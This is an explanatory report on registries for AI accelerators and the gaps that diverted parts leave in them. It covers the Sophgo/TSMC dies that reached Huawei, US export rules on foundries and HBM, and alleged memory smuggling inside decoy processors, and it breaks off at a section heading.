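# AI accelerator parts outside chip registries: diverted dies, memory and boards

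## How an accelerator is made and when a registry first sees it

An AI accelerator is a processor built to train or run AI models, such as Nvidia's H100 or Huawei's Ascend 910C. The developers of the largest AI models run thousands of accelerators together, and governments have come to regard them as something they can count and control. The United States already restricts their export to China. Some researchers have proposed going further with a unit-level registry, which would record the identity, owner and location of each finished accelerator.

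The registry lists only finished accelerators, but each one is assembled from several parts. One or more logic dies, the bare pieces of silicon that do the computing, sit next to several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Each stack is a vertical pile of memory dies, which lets it feed the logic die quickly. An interposer, a thin layer of dense wiring, connects the logic dies to the memory, and boards underneath supply power and links to other machines. All of these parts exist before the accelerator can be registered, and some can be removed from it afterwards. How serious this gap is depends on the order in which the parts are assembled and who has them at each step.

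### From wafer to server

The H100 is a convenient example because much about its construction is public. Nvidia designs the processor but owns no chip factory, so Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest contract chipmaker, fabricates the logic die on silicon wafers 300 millimetres across, a process that takes months. The die measures 814 square millimetres, near the maximum a lithography machine can print in one exposure, so only about sixty fit on a wafer. At this stage the dies are still part of the wafer, which is identified by a code near its edge and its production lot number. Individual dies are identified only by their row and column on the wafer.

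The next step is wafer test. A machine lowers fine needles onto the contacts of each die, runs electrical tests, and records the result for every position in a file called a wafer map. The result is often between pass and fail. The H100's die has 144 compute blocks, and Nvidia sells the server version with 132 of them switched on, so a die with a few defective blocks can still be used. Around this time the manufacturer can also burn permanent data into microscopic fuses on the die. Chipmakers commonly record the lot, wafer and position there, so that this identifier is on the die itself and not only in a factory file. The designer decides whether to do this and in what format, and designers publish little about it.

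A saw or laser then cuts the wafer into separate dies. Each is roughly three centimetres across, with nothing printed on it that a customs officer would recognise. H100 dies normally stay inside TSMC, which also packages them. Other customers have the foundry send their wafers to a packaging and test contractor, known as an OSAT (outsourced semiconductor assembly and test).

The memory comes from different companies. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the world's HBM. They fabricate memory dies on their own wafers, thin them, stack eight or more on a base die, test the stack and ship it as a component. The industry standard for HBM provides for a serial number that a tester can read electronically from each stack. The server version of the H100 has five working stacks, which hold 80 gigabytes in total. Its interposer is also silicon, but it contains only wiring and can't store a number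 electronically. Tracing an interposer therefore requires its maker's wafer records.

Advanced packaging joins these parts. In TSMC's version, machines place the logic dies and memory stacks side by side on a wafer of interposers, cut that wafer into assembled pieces, and fix each piece to a substrate with electrical contacts on its underside. TSMC passes some of the later work to OSATs. The resulting package is the first object in the sequence that most people would recognize as a chip, and usually the first with a readable mark on the outside, such as a part number and a date or lot code. Packaging complicates record-keeping because parts from several firms, each with its own files, become one object with a new number. Unless somebody records which die and which stacks went into each package, an inspector can recover the connection only by powering the package up and reading the numbers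 stored inside.

In final test, the manufacturer or an OSAT runs the package under power, rejects failures and sets the product version. During production, Nvidia also gives each H100 a private cryptographic key, stored in fuses on the die, and signs a certificate for the matching public key. A distant computer can then send the processor a random challenge and check the signature it returns. A correct signature shows that the response came from one particular processor made by Nvidia.

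A contract manufacturer then solders the package onto a module, a small board with power regulators, and gives the module a serial number, which is printed on a label and stored in a memory chip on the board. Eight modules go onto a baseboard, together with switch chips that let the processors exchange data. A server maker such as Dell or Supermicro puts the baseboard into a chassis with ordinary processors, network cards and power supplies, adds a serial number for the whole machine, and ships it to a buyer. Nvidia also sells the H100 as a card for a standard slot, with a single board in place of the module and baseboard.

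### What each identifier follows

By the time an accelerator reaches a data centre, different firms have given it half a dozen identifiers for their own purposes, and these do not all refer to the same piece of hardware. Nvidia's management software, for example, reports a serial number that matches the label on the board and a separate unique identifier for the processor that matches no label. The difference matters little while the unit is whole, but once somebody takes it apart, the identifiers go with different pieces.

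| Identifier | Where it is | What it follows if the unit comes apart |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer number and map position | Files of the foundry and test house | No part, unless the maker also wrote it into the die's fuses |
| Fused die identifier | Logic die | The die; reading it requires power and suitable tools |
| HBM serial number | Base die of each memory stack | The stack; reading it requires power and suitable tools |
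| Package marking | Outer surface of the package | The package |
| Module or card serial number | Label and memory chip on the board | The board, even with the processor gone |
| Cryptographic key | Logic die | The die; it proves something only while the processor works |
| Server serial number | Chassis | The chassis |

A registry that uses printed serial numbers therefore tracks boards, while one that uses fused identifiers or keys tracks logic dies, which is closer to what the registry's designers want. Neither kind tracks the memory. A registry could link the parts in its records by listing several identifiers for each unit, but only if the firms that assemble the unit record which parts they combined and pass that information on.

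### Why anyone wants a registry

The most developed argument for a registry comes from work on verifying compliance with AI training rules. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a system that one or more governments could use to verify that nobody was using large numbers of accelerators to train a model in breach of agreed limits. The accelerators' firmware would occasionally log traces of the computation under way. Inspectors would examine the logs on a random sample of accelerators and compare them with the owner's account of what it had trained.

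This kind of sampling needs a complete list of accelerators, because an owner with a secret stockpile could do the forbidden training on it and present only the rest for inspection. Shavit therefore adds a "chip owner directory" that links each accelerator's unique ID to its owner. An international consortium might have to run the directory, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites for its member states. Owners would have to report resales and damage. If many of one owner's accelerators disappeared or turned up destroyed beyond recognition, the consortium could investigate whether the owner was lying.

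To fill the directory, Shavit would start counting chips at the fabrication plants. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips at the 14-nanometre level or below. The facilities that cut and package wafers are less concentrated, so Shavit wants secure and verifiable transport for the wafers, and later the dies, at every step. If any went missing, the most recent holder would be responsible. The chain of custody would end when the accelerator reached its final owner, and its ID would be entered in the directory under that owner's name only then.

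This arrangement is sensible, but the rule about the last holder works only if somebody notices that dies are missing. Dies often fail tests or break in handling, so an inspector can learn little from a count at each handover without a record of those losses. The directory cannot supply that record because the dies are not yet in it at that stage. Shavit also concedes that hundreds of thousands of accelerators had already reached buyers by 2023, many without the security features the scheme requires, and that governments may be unable even to locate them. Any registry would have to find these older units by some other means. Shavit thinks small purchases by individuals could be exempt if they remain a small share of the total.

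Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes a similar register based on nuclear non-proliferation treaties. Under those treaties, states declare how much nuclear material they have and where, and international inspectors check the declarations. In Baker's hypothetical agreement for AI chips, states would report to an international body the existence, location, technical specifications and unique identifier of every cutting-edge chip, along with the machines that make them. Chips of data-centre quality would be allowed only in production plants, data centres, storage sites, facilities that destroy old chips, or in transit between these for a limited time. Baker presents the agreement as a demonstration that familiar methods could work, and expressly not as a policy recommendation.

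Inspectors pick identifiers at random from a site's list and check that the operator can produce the corresponding chips. A site would have to keep chips for some minimum period after receiving them, so that it could not answer every request by claiming to have just shipped the chip elsewhere. Inspectors or cameras would monitor each chip's destruction at the end of its life. As an alternative to destruction, Baker suggests compulsory storage until the chip is obsolete or unusable.

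Baker estimates the inspectors' workload from the odds of finding a violation by random sampling. If a fraction *f* of the listed chips is involved in a violation and inspectors examine *n* chips at random, their chance of finding at least one offending chip is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. For a 90% chance, *n* must be about 2.3 divided by *f*. Baker assumes 2.5 billion usable chips, deliberately far above production at the time, and a violation that needs between 10,000 and 100,000 of them. Inspectors would then have to examine 58,000 chips a year for the larger violation or 580,000 for the smaller. Baker estimates that the IAEA already examines roughly 140,000 items a year in physical inventories and also checks 25,000 seals, so the workload looks heavy but not unreasonable.

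The arithmetic holds for chips on the list. An accelerator assembled from unlisted parts has no identifier for inspectors to draw, so a larger sample does not help. Baker supplements sampling with head counts in server rooms, searches of supposedly chip-free areas, satellite images, monitoring of purchases and tips from informants. But the sites Baker would watch are fabrication plants and their suppliers, data centres, storage and destruction sites, and vehicles in transit. Packaging plants and board makers are not listed separately, though much of the H100's assembly happens there.

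The nuclear record gives some reason to worry about this. Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards, but those safeguards repeatedly failed to detect facilities that states had not declared. Chips differ from uranium, so the comparison is limited. Still, it suggests that a registry will be weakest at tracking parts that have not yet been entered or that an entry no longer covers.

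### What the law requires today

No international registry of AI accelerators exists, and the schemes of Shavit and Baker remain proposals. United States export controls list advanced computing chips under ECCN 3A090, and exporters need a licence or other authorisation to send them to restricted destinations. A licence covers a transaction, but it is not by itself a record of where the accelerator is a year later.

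The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would partly fill that gap. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of Supermicro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). Its backers then attached it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress reliably passes. *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* (Chalfant, 2026) reported that by late August the Senate's version of the defence bill contained it and two related measures. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave what *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes as the last approval the three bills needed to join the package.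 The package was not yet law, but congressional leaders expected to release its text within days.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version of the bill that the House committee passed. Within a year of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered products that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether a product has been illegally diverted. It may be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic audits or inventories at the end user's approved site would qualify. Rehman, who acknowledges having no legal training, fairly objects that "periodic" does not mean random or unannounced, so an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move products beforehand.

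A stricter option is for the accelerator itself to send a location signal, though whether this is practical has been disputed. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, later said that Nvidia representatives had told him privately that the company could implement them. He said this in an interview with MIT Technology Review, relayed in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, so Foster is the only source for this account.

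Even if Foster is right, a location signal needs a working processor with power and a connection, so a die in a tray or a memory stack cannot send one. An earlier version, which Representative Bill Huizenga submitted as an amendment in August 2025 (House Rules Committee, 2025), would have required the mechanism before a product left for a foreign country or changed hands inside one. Both versions cover products on their way to or between foreign users, but not what happened to their parts earlier at the packaging plant.

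### The registration point

An item's registration point is the production step at which it first enters the registry. Shavit's directory records an accelerator's owner at final delivery, although its custody rules start at the wafer. A registry built on printed serial numbers could not start before the module or card exists, while one built on fused identifiers could in principle start at wafer test. Nuclear accounting also has a registration point partway through production. Baker notes that the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards explicitly exclude uranium mines and mills. A later agreement, the Additional Protocol, gave inspectors access to mines and mills but did not require states to keep detailed accounts for them. The best registration point for accelerators depends on how parts have been diverted.

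Parts can leave the supply chain before or after the registration point. A part that leaves before it never has a registry entry. This has happened with logic dies that TSMC made for a Chinese customer, Sophgo, and that ended up in Huawei's processors. It can also happen with HBM, which has its own export rules and can be shipped inside other products. The registry contains no error in such a case. Every listed unit may be where it should be while somebody else builds accelerators from parts that were never listed.

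After a unit is registered, someone can remove a part from it while its registry entry stays the same. For example, if a registry lists an H100 by its module's serial number, a workshop could remove the package and solder it onto a different board. The old module would still be in the data centre, with a label that matches the registry. An inspector who read only the label would miss the removal, but turning the unit on and requesting a signature would reveal it. This check is less useful when the owner has reported a unit as broken, sent it for repair or written it off as scrap, because the inspector then expects it not to respond. The memory, or even the processor, from such a unit may still work.

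Both openings involve genuine parts from known factories, so they differ from forged identities, where somebody gives one unit another unit's number, and from secret factories, whose output nobody has counted.

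## Processor dies diverted before packaging

In the largest publicly known diversion of accelerator parts, the Chinese electronics company Huawei obtained logic dies made by TSMC. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020, when new US rules began to require a licence for chips that foundries made to Huawei's designs with American technology. Yet Huawei obtained millions of Ascend dies from TSMC in 2023 and 2024, according to a letter to the Commerce Department from John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026). TSMC's recorded customer was another Chinese company, Sophgo, which Moolenaar calls a front for Huawei.

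### The Sophgo orders

Sophgo is a chip designer allied with Bitmain, which supplies cryptocurrency mining machines. According to Moolenaar's letter, Sophgo ordered roughly $500 million worth of wafers as if they were for its own products. The dies left TSMC unpackaged.

In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to study them, found a TSMC-made die in a Huawei Ascend 910B. TechInsights alerted TSMC, which reported the matter to the US government, matched the die to the one it was making for Sophgo, and suspended shipments to Sophgo. In November the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending China chips of 7 nanometres or below that could be used for AI, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). In January 2025 the department added Sophgo to its Entity List, which names companies that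 exporters may not supply without a licence.

All three companies deny wrongdoing. Sophgo said it had never had any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei, and that it had sent TSMC the results of an investigation to prove it. Huawei said it had produced no chips through TSMC since the 2020 rules took effect. TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020 and was cooperating with the authorities. TSMC's statement can be true if TSMC did not know where the dies were going. Sophgo's statement is much harder to reconcile with a die that TSMC made for Sophgo and TechInsights found inside a Huawei product. But nobody has published evidence of how the dies got from Sophgo to Huawei, and no court has examined the question.

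A year later TechInsights took apart several samples of the Ascend 910C, a newer model that combines two logic dies in one package. It concluded that TSMC had made those dies too, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). This makes it unlikely that the 2024 discovery was a stray sample. The teardowns can't show how many such dies Huawei had, but they fit the common view that it stockpiled them before TSMC cut Sophgo off and was still using them.

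### How many dies

Public discussion relies on two estimates. In March 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, reported, citing government officials, that TSMC had made more than 2 million of the dies and that Huawei had all of them. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) put the number at more than 2.9 million in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. They write for SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on the chip industry and made the estimate itself.

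| Estimate | Source | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More than 2 million dies | CSIS, March 2025 | Government officials |
| More than 2.9 million dies | Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | SemiAnalysis's own estimate |

Both figures are minimums, so they don't strictly conflict, but the gap of 900,000 dies is wide for anyone estimating how many accelerators are missing from a registry. The letter from the House Select Committee on China cites SemiAnalysis for the wafers' value and for Huawei's access to the dies, so it isn't a third, independent estimate that could narrow the gap.

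Either number is large compared with Huawei's output. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend units in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025, using dies from both TSMC and SMIC, China's largest foundry. They say the totals would have been much lower without the stock of TSMC dies. In September 2025 they expected that stock to run out within nine months, though they already thought memory was limiting production more than dies were. If they were right, most of the diverted dies are now inside finished accelerators.

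### The threatened penalty and later suspicions

As far as the public record shows, TSMC has paid no $1 billion penalty, although many articles mention one. The figure comes from unnamed sources whom Reuters quoted in April 2025, when the Commerce Department had taken no official action. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* explains that US rules allow a penalty of up to twice the value of the unauthorised transactions. The maximum for $500 million of wafers would therefore be $1 billion. In such cases the department typically sends the company a proposed charging letter that lists the violations and shows how the fine was calculated, and the company has 30 days to respond.

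Later events also suggest that no penalty followed. In February 2026 the equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million over illegal shipments to SMIC. Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026) ranks this as the second-highest penalty in the history of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. The highest was a $300 million settlement with the disk-drive maker Seagate in 2023, so BIS had not imposed a $1 billion fine by February 2026. Moolenaar still wrote of a "potential" penalty in August 2026, and no announcement has appeared since.

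If BIS acts, the penalty could be well below $1 billion. Applied Materials paid the legal maximum, twice the value of its shipments. But in June 2026 BIS (2026) announced a $36 million settlement with the German company Bosch over about $72 million worth of components for Huawei or its affiliates. That settlement was about half the value of the components. At these two ratios, TSMC's penalty would be between $250 million and $1 billion.

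Sophgo may not have been the last such customer. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei kept using shell companies to get chips from TSMC. They point to the switches that connect accelerators in Huawei's largest systems and to the Kunpeng 930, a general-purpose data-centre processor made on TSMC's 5-nanometre process. The evidence is weaker than for Sophgo. A 5-nanometre die in a Huawei product could be old stock, because TSMC was still lawfully making such chips for Huawei in 2020. Neither product is an AI accelerator, so a registry would not list them.

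The House Select Committee on China also says that TSMC has cut ties with other firms over similar concerns, but does not name the firms. Moolenaar asked BIS to tell the committee by the end of August 2026 whether it had found more diversion of this kind. BIS has not published an answer.

Chinese designers' use of foreign foundries is not in itself a sign of diversion. Several Chinese AI chip makers were still manufacturing through Samsung's and TSMC's supply chains before the US tightened its rules in November 2026, according to Caixin's *美国新规收紧中国芯片企业海外代工渠道 影响何如？* (2026). A foundry therefore has to distinguish disguised orders from lawful ones that look much the same.

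### Why a registry would have missed the dies

If a registry had existed in 2023 and every approved accelerator maker had honestly reported each finished unit, none of Sophgo's dies would have appeared in it. TSMC finished no accelerators for Sophgo, and somebody else joined the dies to memory at another site. Huawei, which sold the finished product, was under US restrictions and had no reason to report to a registry run by the US or its allies.

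Moving registration earlier, to TSMC's packaging lines, would have made no difference because these dies never reached them. Registration at wafer test would have recorded the dies, but as Sophgo's, with whatever description Sophgo had supplied. A registry that listed only accelerator dies might then have omitted them.

Shavit's proposal avoids this last problem because it counts chips from the fabrication plant onward, whatever the customer says they are for. Under it, Sophgo, as the last known holder, would have had to account for at least 2 million dies. It could have lied again, but it would have needed to produce a matching number of finished products, which is much harder than misdescribing a design. Without such a requirement, discovery depended on an outside laboratory obtaining and opening a Huawei accelerator. By then, TSMC had been delivering dies since the previous year.

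### The foundry rule of January 2025

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), usually called the foundry due diligence rule, moved the burden of proof onto the foundry and its customer. BIS published the rule on 16 January, and companies had to comply from 31 January.

Until then, BIS had told foundries to treat a product with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors as a warning sign. The agency came to see this as inadequate because some chips with fewer transistors still exceed the performance limits of ECCN 3A090. A customer could also order a die just below the transistor threshold and have a packaging contractor build it into a product above it. Even a foundry that does its own packaging may not know how powerful a chip is, since its contract may forbid it to analyse the customer's design files, and performance is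 hard to judge from those files anyway. BIS therefore based the new rule on the manufacturing process and the number of transistors, both of which companies in the supply chain can verify.

Under the rule, a foundry or OSAT that wants to export a logic chip must presume that the chip falls under 3A090.a, the paragraph for advanced data-centre chips, if it uses the "16/14 nanometer node" or below, or non-planar transistors. (Non-planar transistors, used in all leading processes, rise above the silicon surface.) The presumption therefore covers phone processors and network chips as well as accelerators. The company must follow the 3A090.a licensing rules unless it overcomes the presumption in one of three ways.

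One way depends on who designed the chip. BIS keeps a list of approved designers, which at first named 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Google's parent Alphabet. A company not on the list can be an "authorized" designer if it has its headquarters in Taiwan or in a country in Country Groups A:1 or A:5, which consist largely of US allies and partners in export control. It must not be located in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5, which includes China), or have an ultimate parent with headquarters in any of these places. An authorized designer must also agree to supply information about itself and its chips, which the foundry passes to BIS.

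Alternatively, the foundry can package the die itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and attest to the transistor count of the final package. That count must be below 30 billion. For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports completed in 2027 and 40 billion for those completed in 2029 or later. The explanatory text gives no separate figure for 2028.

An OSAT on BIS's list of approved packagers can make the same attestation, with the same limits, for a die it packages. The initial list had 24 companies, including ASE, Amkor, Samsung and TSMC. BIS and other agencies vetted each company using public sources and other information available to the government.

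Nobody has to count actual transistors. BIS defines an approximate count for each die as the number of transistors that the manufacturing process can fit into a square millimetre, multiplied by the die's area. For a package with several dies the total is

*N* = *d*₁*A*₁ + *d*₂*A*₂ + …

where *d* is the density for each die's process and *A* is its area in square millimetres. Real designs seldom reach the maximum density everywhere, so the formula tends to overstate the count. The advantage is that the foundry knows both quantities without asking the customer. A designer who splits one large processor into several small dies gains nothing if they all go into the same package, since the formula adds them together.

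Foundries must also send BIS a quarterly report on each authorized designer. It contains the designer's name, address and contact person, a completed vetting form, and the product names, model numbers where known, and quantities of 3A090.a chips sold. The form covers warning signs, such as doubts about whether the designer is a legitimate business, a freight forwarder listed as the final destination, or a buyer who seems to be overpaying. The foundry must investigate any unresolved warning sign before going ahead. Reports are due about a month after each quarter ends, so BIS may not learn of a sale until up to four months after it happens.

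### Sophgo's order under the rule

The rule would have stopped Sophgo's order even if no one had discovered the connection to Huawei. Sophgo could not have been an approved or authorized designer because it is headquartered in China. TSMC did not package the dies, so it could not have attested to the final count.

An approved outsourced assembly and test company (OSAT) could not have attested that the chip was under the 30-billion-transistor limit either. Common estimates put TSMC's 7-nanometre process at about 90 million transistors per square millimetre, so the limit corresponds to about 330 square millimetres of silicon. Published estimates of the Ascend 910B's logic die are above 600 square millimetres, which implies roughly 54 billion transistors or more before the packager added anything else. TSMC would therefore have needed a licence regardless of what Sophgo said the chip was for.

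A better-prepared front company could evade these checks more easily. Authorized status depends on where a designer and its ultimate parent are based, and an owner could hide behind a real office in Taiwan or Europe. The vetting form might expose a crude shell company, but the foundry fills it in partly from what the customer provides, and the foundry earns money from the order. The quantities reported each quarter could help BIS notice a small firm buying far more dies than it could plausibly sell, but they do not show where the dies went next.

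The packager's attestation has a different weakness, which matters more for a registry. It is good evidence of what a finished package is, but it can't replace a count of the parts, and the rule's reporting duties don't include comparing the dies a packager receives with the packages it ships. If an approved OSAT received 100,000 dies, shipped 80,000 packages and recorded the rest as defective, its statement about the 80,000 could be accurate even if someone diverted working dies from the other 20,000.

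BIS also relies on the approved designers and doesn't require foundries to file quarterly reports on them, so the reports leave out most of the world's leading accelerators. This is reasonable for export control, since Nvidia has little to gain from misdescribing its own dies to TSMC, but a registry could not use the reports as a list of accelerator dies. The reports give quantities by product and no identifiers for individual dies, so they could serve at most as a check on totals.

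Finally, the rule applies only to future exports. It cannot recover the dies Huawei already has, and the United States can't count on it to control what Chinese foundries make and sell inside China.

### What is in force in December 2026

For more than a year it was unclear how much of the foundry rule still applied. The worldwide licence requirement behind it first appeared in the AI Diffusion Rule, a broader January 2025 system for licensing accelerator exports to nearly every country, and in May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce that rule. A foundry could then argue that it no longer needed a licence to send unpackaged dies to an unapproved designer outside China, even if the presumption formally remained in place. The House Select Committee on China raised this possibility in August 2026, but noted that, to its knowledge, TSMC and other foundries had kept following the foundry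 rule.

In guidance issued on 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that a 2023 licence requirement still covered companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, including their subsidiaries abroad, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). The requirement would catch an openly declared foreign subsidiary of a Chinese chip designer, but would not by itself catch a front company whose Chinese ownership was unknown.

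A new rule, in effect since 19 November 2026, formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule and kept the foundry presumption in a stricter form. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it restored the earlier licence requirements for advanced computing items going to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which include China and Russia. It added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand to the countries covered because of the risk of diversion, with an exclusion for qualifying buyers that have a US headquarters or parent. It is less clear how much the presumption matters for dies going to designers elsewhere. Moolenaar had suggested covering those dies with a separate worldwide licence requirement for foundries.

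The same rule also limits who can rely on a transistor count. If a designer or its ultimate parent is based in any of the countries just named, an attestation from the foundry or an approved OSAT no longer overcomes the presumption. The designer needs approved or authorized status, according to a South Korean technology newspaper report, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026). The purpose is to stop Chinese-backed companies in Southeast Asia from keeping each chip below the limit and ordering from Korean or Taiwanese foundries. Small designers without approved status were the main users of these attestations, so some legitimate firms will also lose a convenient route. A front company in a country not on the list can still use an attestation.

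The January 2025 rule let qualifying designers use authorized status without applying for approval until 13 April 2026, and BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved that date to 31 December. From then on, a designer will be authorized only if it has applied for approved status, and only for 180 days after it applies.

| Part of the foundry rule | Position on 5 December 2026 |
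|---|---|
| Presumption that an advanced logic chip falls under 3A090.a | In force |
| Exception for approved designers | In force |
| Exception for authorized designers | In force; from 31 December only for applicants, for 180 days |
| Transistor count from the foundry or an approved OSAT | In force with a limit of 30 billion, but not for designers in or owned from the countries that the November rule names |
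| Higher limits for packages without HBM | Begin in 2027 |
| Quarterly reports from foundries | In force for authorized designers only |

The December deadline will make the quarterly reports less useful for checking a registry. Once an authorized designer wins approval, the foundry no longer has to report that designer's purchases. BIS will have examined these companies more closely, but it will routinely receive fewer figures on how many dies they buy.

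## Memory stacks diverted inside other products

The logic dies that Huawei obtained through Sophgo were of little use for AI without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and Chinese companies could not make enough of it. Grunewald and Akula (2026) estimate in *High-Bandwidth Memory* that SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron account for 97% of the world's HBM wafer production, and that HBM makes up half the production cost of an AI accelerator. China's leading memory maker, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), was then producing second-generation HBM, comparable to what South Korean companies first made in 2016.

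Governments can restrict HBM separately because its makers sell it as a component, and they have few sellers to monitor. But a stack can be shipped with a processor that has nothing to do with the stack's final use.

### The control on separate stacks

Before December 2024, US rules restricted exports of accelerators to China but not of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added paragraph c, which covers HBM stacks, to ECCN 3A090. The bureau announced the rule on 2 December and required compliance with the HBM control from 31 December.

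The control depends on "memory bandwidth density", which is the amount of data a stack can transfer per second divided by the area it covers:

*D* = *B* / *A*

A memory stack falls under 3A090.c if its bandwidth density is greater than 2. Density is the stack's bandwidth in gigabytes per second divided by its area in square millimetres. BIS chose density because a limit on bandwidth alone would let a designer replace each large stack with several small ones below the limit. Memory above the threshold is covered even if it does not follow the industry's HBM standard.

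Huawei's Ascend 910C, for example, has eight stacks. Figures from Epoch AI, a research group, imply a total memory bandwidth of 3.2 terabytes per second, or about 400 gigabytes per second for each stack. Stacks of this generation, called HBM2E, cover roughly 110 square millimetres, so the density is 400 / 110, or about 3.6 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. A stack with this bandwidth would fall outside the control only if it covered at least 200 square millimetres. BIS stated in 2024 that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the threshold, so Patel and colleagues are wrong to describe the rule as covering only memory more advanced than HBM2E.

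A company needs a licence to send controlled stacks to China, Macau or another D:5 country, or to send them anywhere else if it knows they are for a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in one of those places. The rule covers stacks that Samsung and SK Hynix make in South Korea, because they use American technology. BIS presumes that it will refuse applications involving Chinese companies. License Exception HBM lets some stacks with a density below 3.3 go to packaging plants in China, on conditions that can include counting the stacks that come back. The 910C's stacks are too dense to qualify.

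Under the 2024 rule, a South Korean company can send stacks to a Taiwanese packager for a Taiwanese customer without a licence. The first licence check comes when somebody exports the memory to China, and by then it may be inside a package that no longer counts as memory under the rule.

### The exclusion for processors

Almost every advanced accelerator contains HBM, so BIS had to decide how to treat stacks already part of another product. It excluded from its HBM control packages that combine HBM with logic "where the dominant function of the co-packaged integrated circuit is processing." Other paragraphs of 3A090 control these packages according to their computing performance and performance per unit of area. A package below those limits can avoid the restrictions on advanced chips no matter how much memory it holds.

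The Bureau of Industry and Security said that it was concerned about HBM exported by itself, and that once the memory was built into a larger product, the controls on that product were sufficient. This follows the general principle of export control that a machine's classification, rather than that of its parts, decides whether it needs a licence. According to the law firm Covington, a stack's bandwidth density also plays no part in classifying a computer that contains it. The principle is sensible unless someone buys the machine to remove its parts.

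A decoy processor exploits the exception to that assumption. It is a weak processor joined to HBM so that the package is classed as an uncontrolled product. BIS anticipated a crude version of this, so HBM permanently attached to a logic chip designed only as the memory's control interface stays under 3A090.c. A decoy differs from that version because it can compute, though too slowly for anyone to want it as a processor.

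It is doubtful that the exclusion covers such a package. TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors* (2026) argues that processing is hardly the dominant function of a package whose value lies almost entirely in its memory. But BIS's explanation includes no test for dominance, such as a share of cost or silicon area, so a customs officer has nothing to measure if an exporter points to a working processor. Exporters who know that Huawei will receive the memory face a separate restriction, because Huawei is on the Entity List, which applies whatever the product's classification.

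### The allegations about CoAsia and Faraday

SemiAnalysis made the first public allegation of this kind in April 2025. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) wrote in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* that CoAsia Electronics, Samsung's sole HBM distributor in Greater China, was shipping HBM2E to Faraday Technology, a Taiwanese company that designs chips for other firms. By their account, Faraday had the packaging contractor SPIL join the memory to a cheap 16-nanometre logic die, then sent the packages to China, where buyers could recover the memory. Patel et al. considered the shipments technically legal.

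Faraday denied breaking export rules and said it had no ties to Huawei. Its president, Steve Wang, told the Taipei Times that HBM could not be recovered by desoldering, according to TechRadar.

The published evidence is circumstantial. CoAsia's revenue rose sharply in 2025, just after the control took effect, but a memory distributor's revenue can rise for many reasons. SemiAnalysis disclosed its suspicions privately in late January and publicly later. By September, Patel and colleagues believed the shipments had stopped because CoAsia's revenue had returned to normal, though they warned that HBM might still be reaching China from other sources. The timing makes the allegation more plausible but does not prove it, since a lawful customer might also have withdrawn after such publicity.

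Epoch AI estimated the amount of memory from the companies' revenue. It treated revenue above the usual level as income from smuggling, assumed a price of $15 per gigabyte, and assigned 80% of the memory to Huawei. For 2025, it estimated that Huawei received enough memory for about 150,000 Ascend 910Cs, or 1.2 million 16-gigabyte stacks, before any packaging losses. Epoch AI calls the estimate highly speculative. The estimate also assumes the memory was HBM3 or HBM3E, which are newer than the HBM2E in the original allegation.

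In February 2026 Grunewald and Akula were still urging BIS to investigate whether Taiwanese or South Korean companies had knowingly broken the rules. They repeated SemiAnalysis's judgement that the route had closed, but thought others would probably try something similar or were already doing so.

### The report of November 2026

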